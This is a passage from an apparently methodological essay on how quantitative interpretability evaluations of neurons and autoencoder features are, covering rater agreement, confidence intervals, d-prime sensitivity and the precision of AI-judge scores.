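| Study | Measures a quantity? | Independent of the observer? | Could refute a claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two authors judge 30 features | Yes, the number they accept | Unknown | Yes, but mainly a claim about their own judgements |
| A crowd gives 2,400 responses | Yes for votes, doubtful for mean ratings | Unknown without a measure of agreement | Yes, that people prefer one method |
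| People choose which image activates a neuron | Yes, the share of correct answers | Mostly, because activations decide what is correct | Yes, that they can do better than chance |
| An AI judge gives a score to three decimals | Depends on the judge's task | Independent of human raters but not of the model | Yes, if the expected difference is larger than the judge's error |

Kissane and colleagues report the share of interpretable features in a table with two automatic measures, and give exact confidence intervals. The intervals account for the sampling of features but not for differences between raters. They are still useful for checking the paper's claim that a majority of features were interpretable in every autoencoder. The claim is true of the samples, but for 3 of the 14 autoencoders, the 95% interval extends below half. The lowest share was 60%, with an interval from 41% to 77%. If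 Kissane and colleagues had predicted that most features in a given layer would be interpretable, a count of 10 or fewer out of 30 would have been good evidence against that prediction.

In their section on the crowd study, Bai and colleagues report mean ratings, margins of error and vote shares, but no measure of agreement among workers. The results still show that workers were responding to something in the descriptions. Random answers would have given the four methods nearly the same mean, but on ResNet-50 the highest mean was one point above the lowest. However, workers could produce such a gap simply by preferring full phrases to single words, without agreeing about any single neuron. The individual answers would show whether workers also agreed about which of Describe-and-Dissect's descriptions were good.

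A forced-choice task with a correct answer does well on most criteria for quantitative evidence, because each answer can be checked against the neuron's activations. But the percentage of correct answers doesn't necessarily measure how well people understand a neuron. In the experiment by Borowski and colleagues, participants shown several reference images answered correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images. With only one reference image, the figures were 73% and 65%. The gaps look similar, at 10 and 8 percentage points.

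Psychologists often convert the share of correct answers in such a task, p, into a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = √2 × z(p),

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the curve below it. The four percentages become 1.99, 1.29, 0.87 and 0.54, so the gap is 0.69 with several reference images and 0.32 with one. It has gone from slightly larger to more than twice as large. Photographs win either way, but how much more they help in one condition than in the other depends on which scale one believes, just as it does for ratings.

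An AI judge's scores often look the most quantitative of all. In *C2R*, the scores of two autoencoder designs differed by only 0.003. These scores are shares of correct predictions, which are real quantities, but estimating the third decimal place reliably takes a lot of data. With scores around 0.92, a standard error of 0.0005 would require about 294,000 independent predictions, or nearly 20,000 features at 15 predictions each. When the judge gives ratings from 1 to 5 instead, the decimals mean even less, because replacing a person with GPT-4o doesn't make the steps of the scale equal.

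A score can depend on the judge as well as the description. Only about 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or higher with Bills and colleagues' simulator, and Feldhus and Kopf point out that even a high score could reflect the simulator's skill at matching patterns more than the quality of the description. Running the same judge twice shows little about this, because it will probably repeat its mistakes. A different judge may not make the same ones, as the disagreements between the two models in *From Input to Output* suggest.
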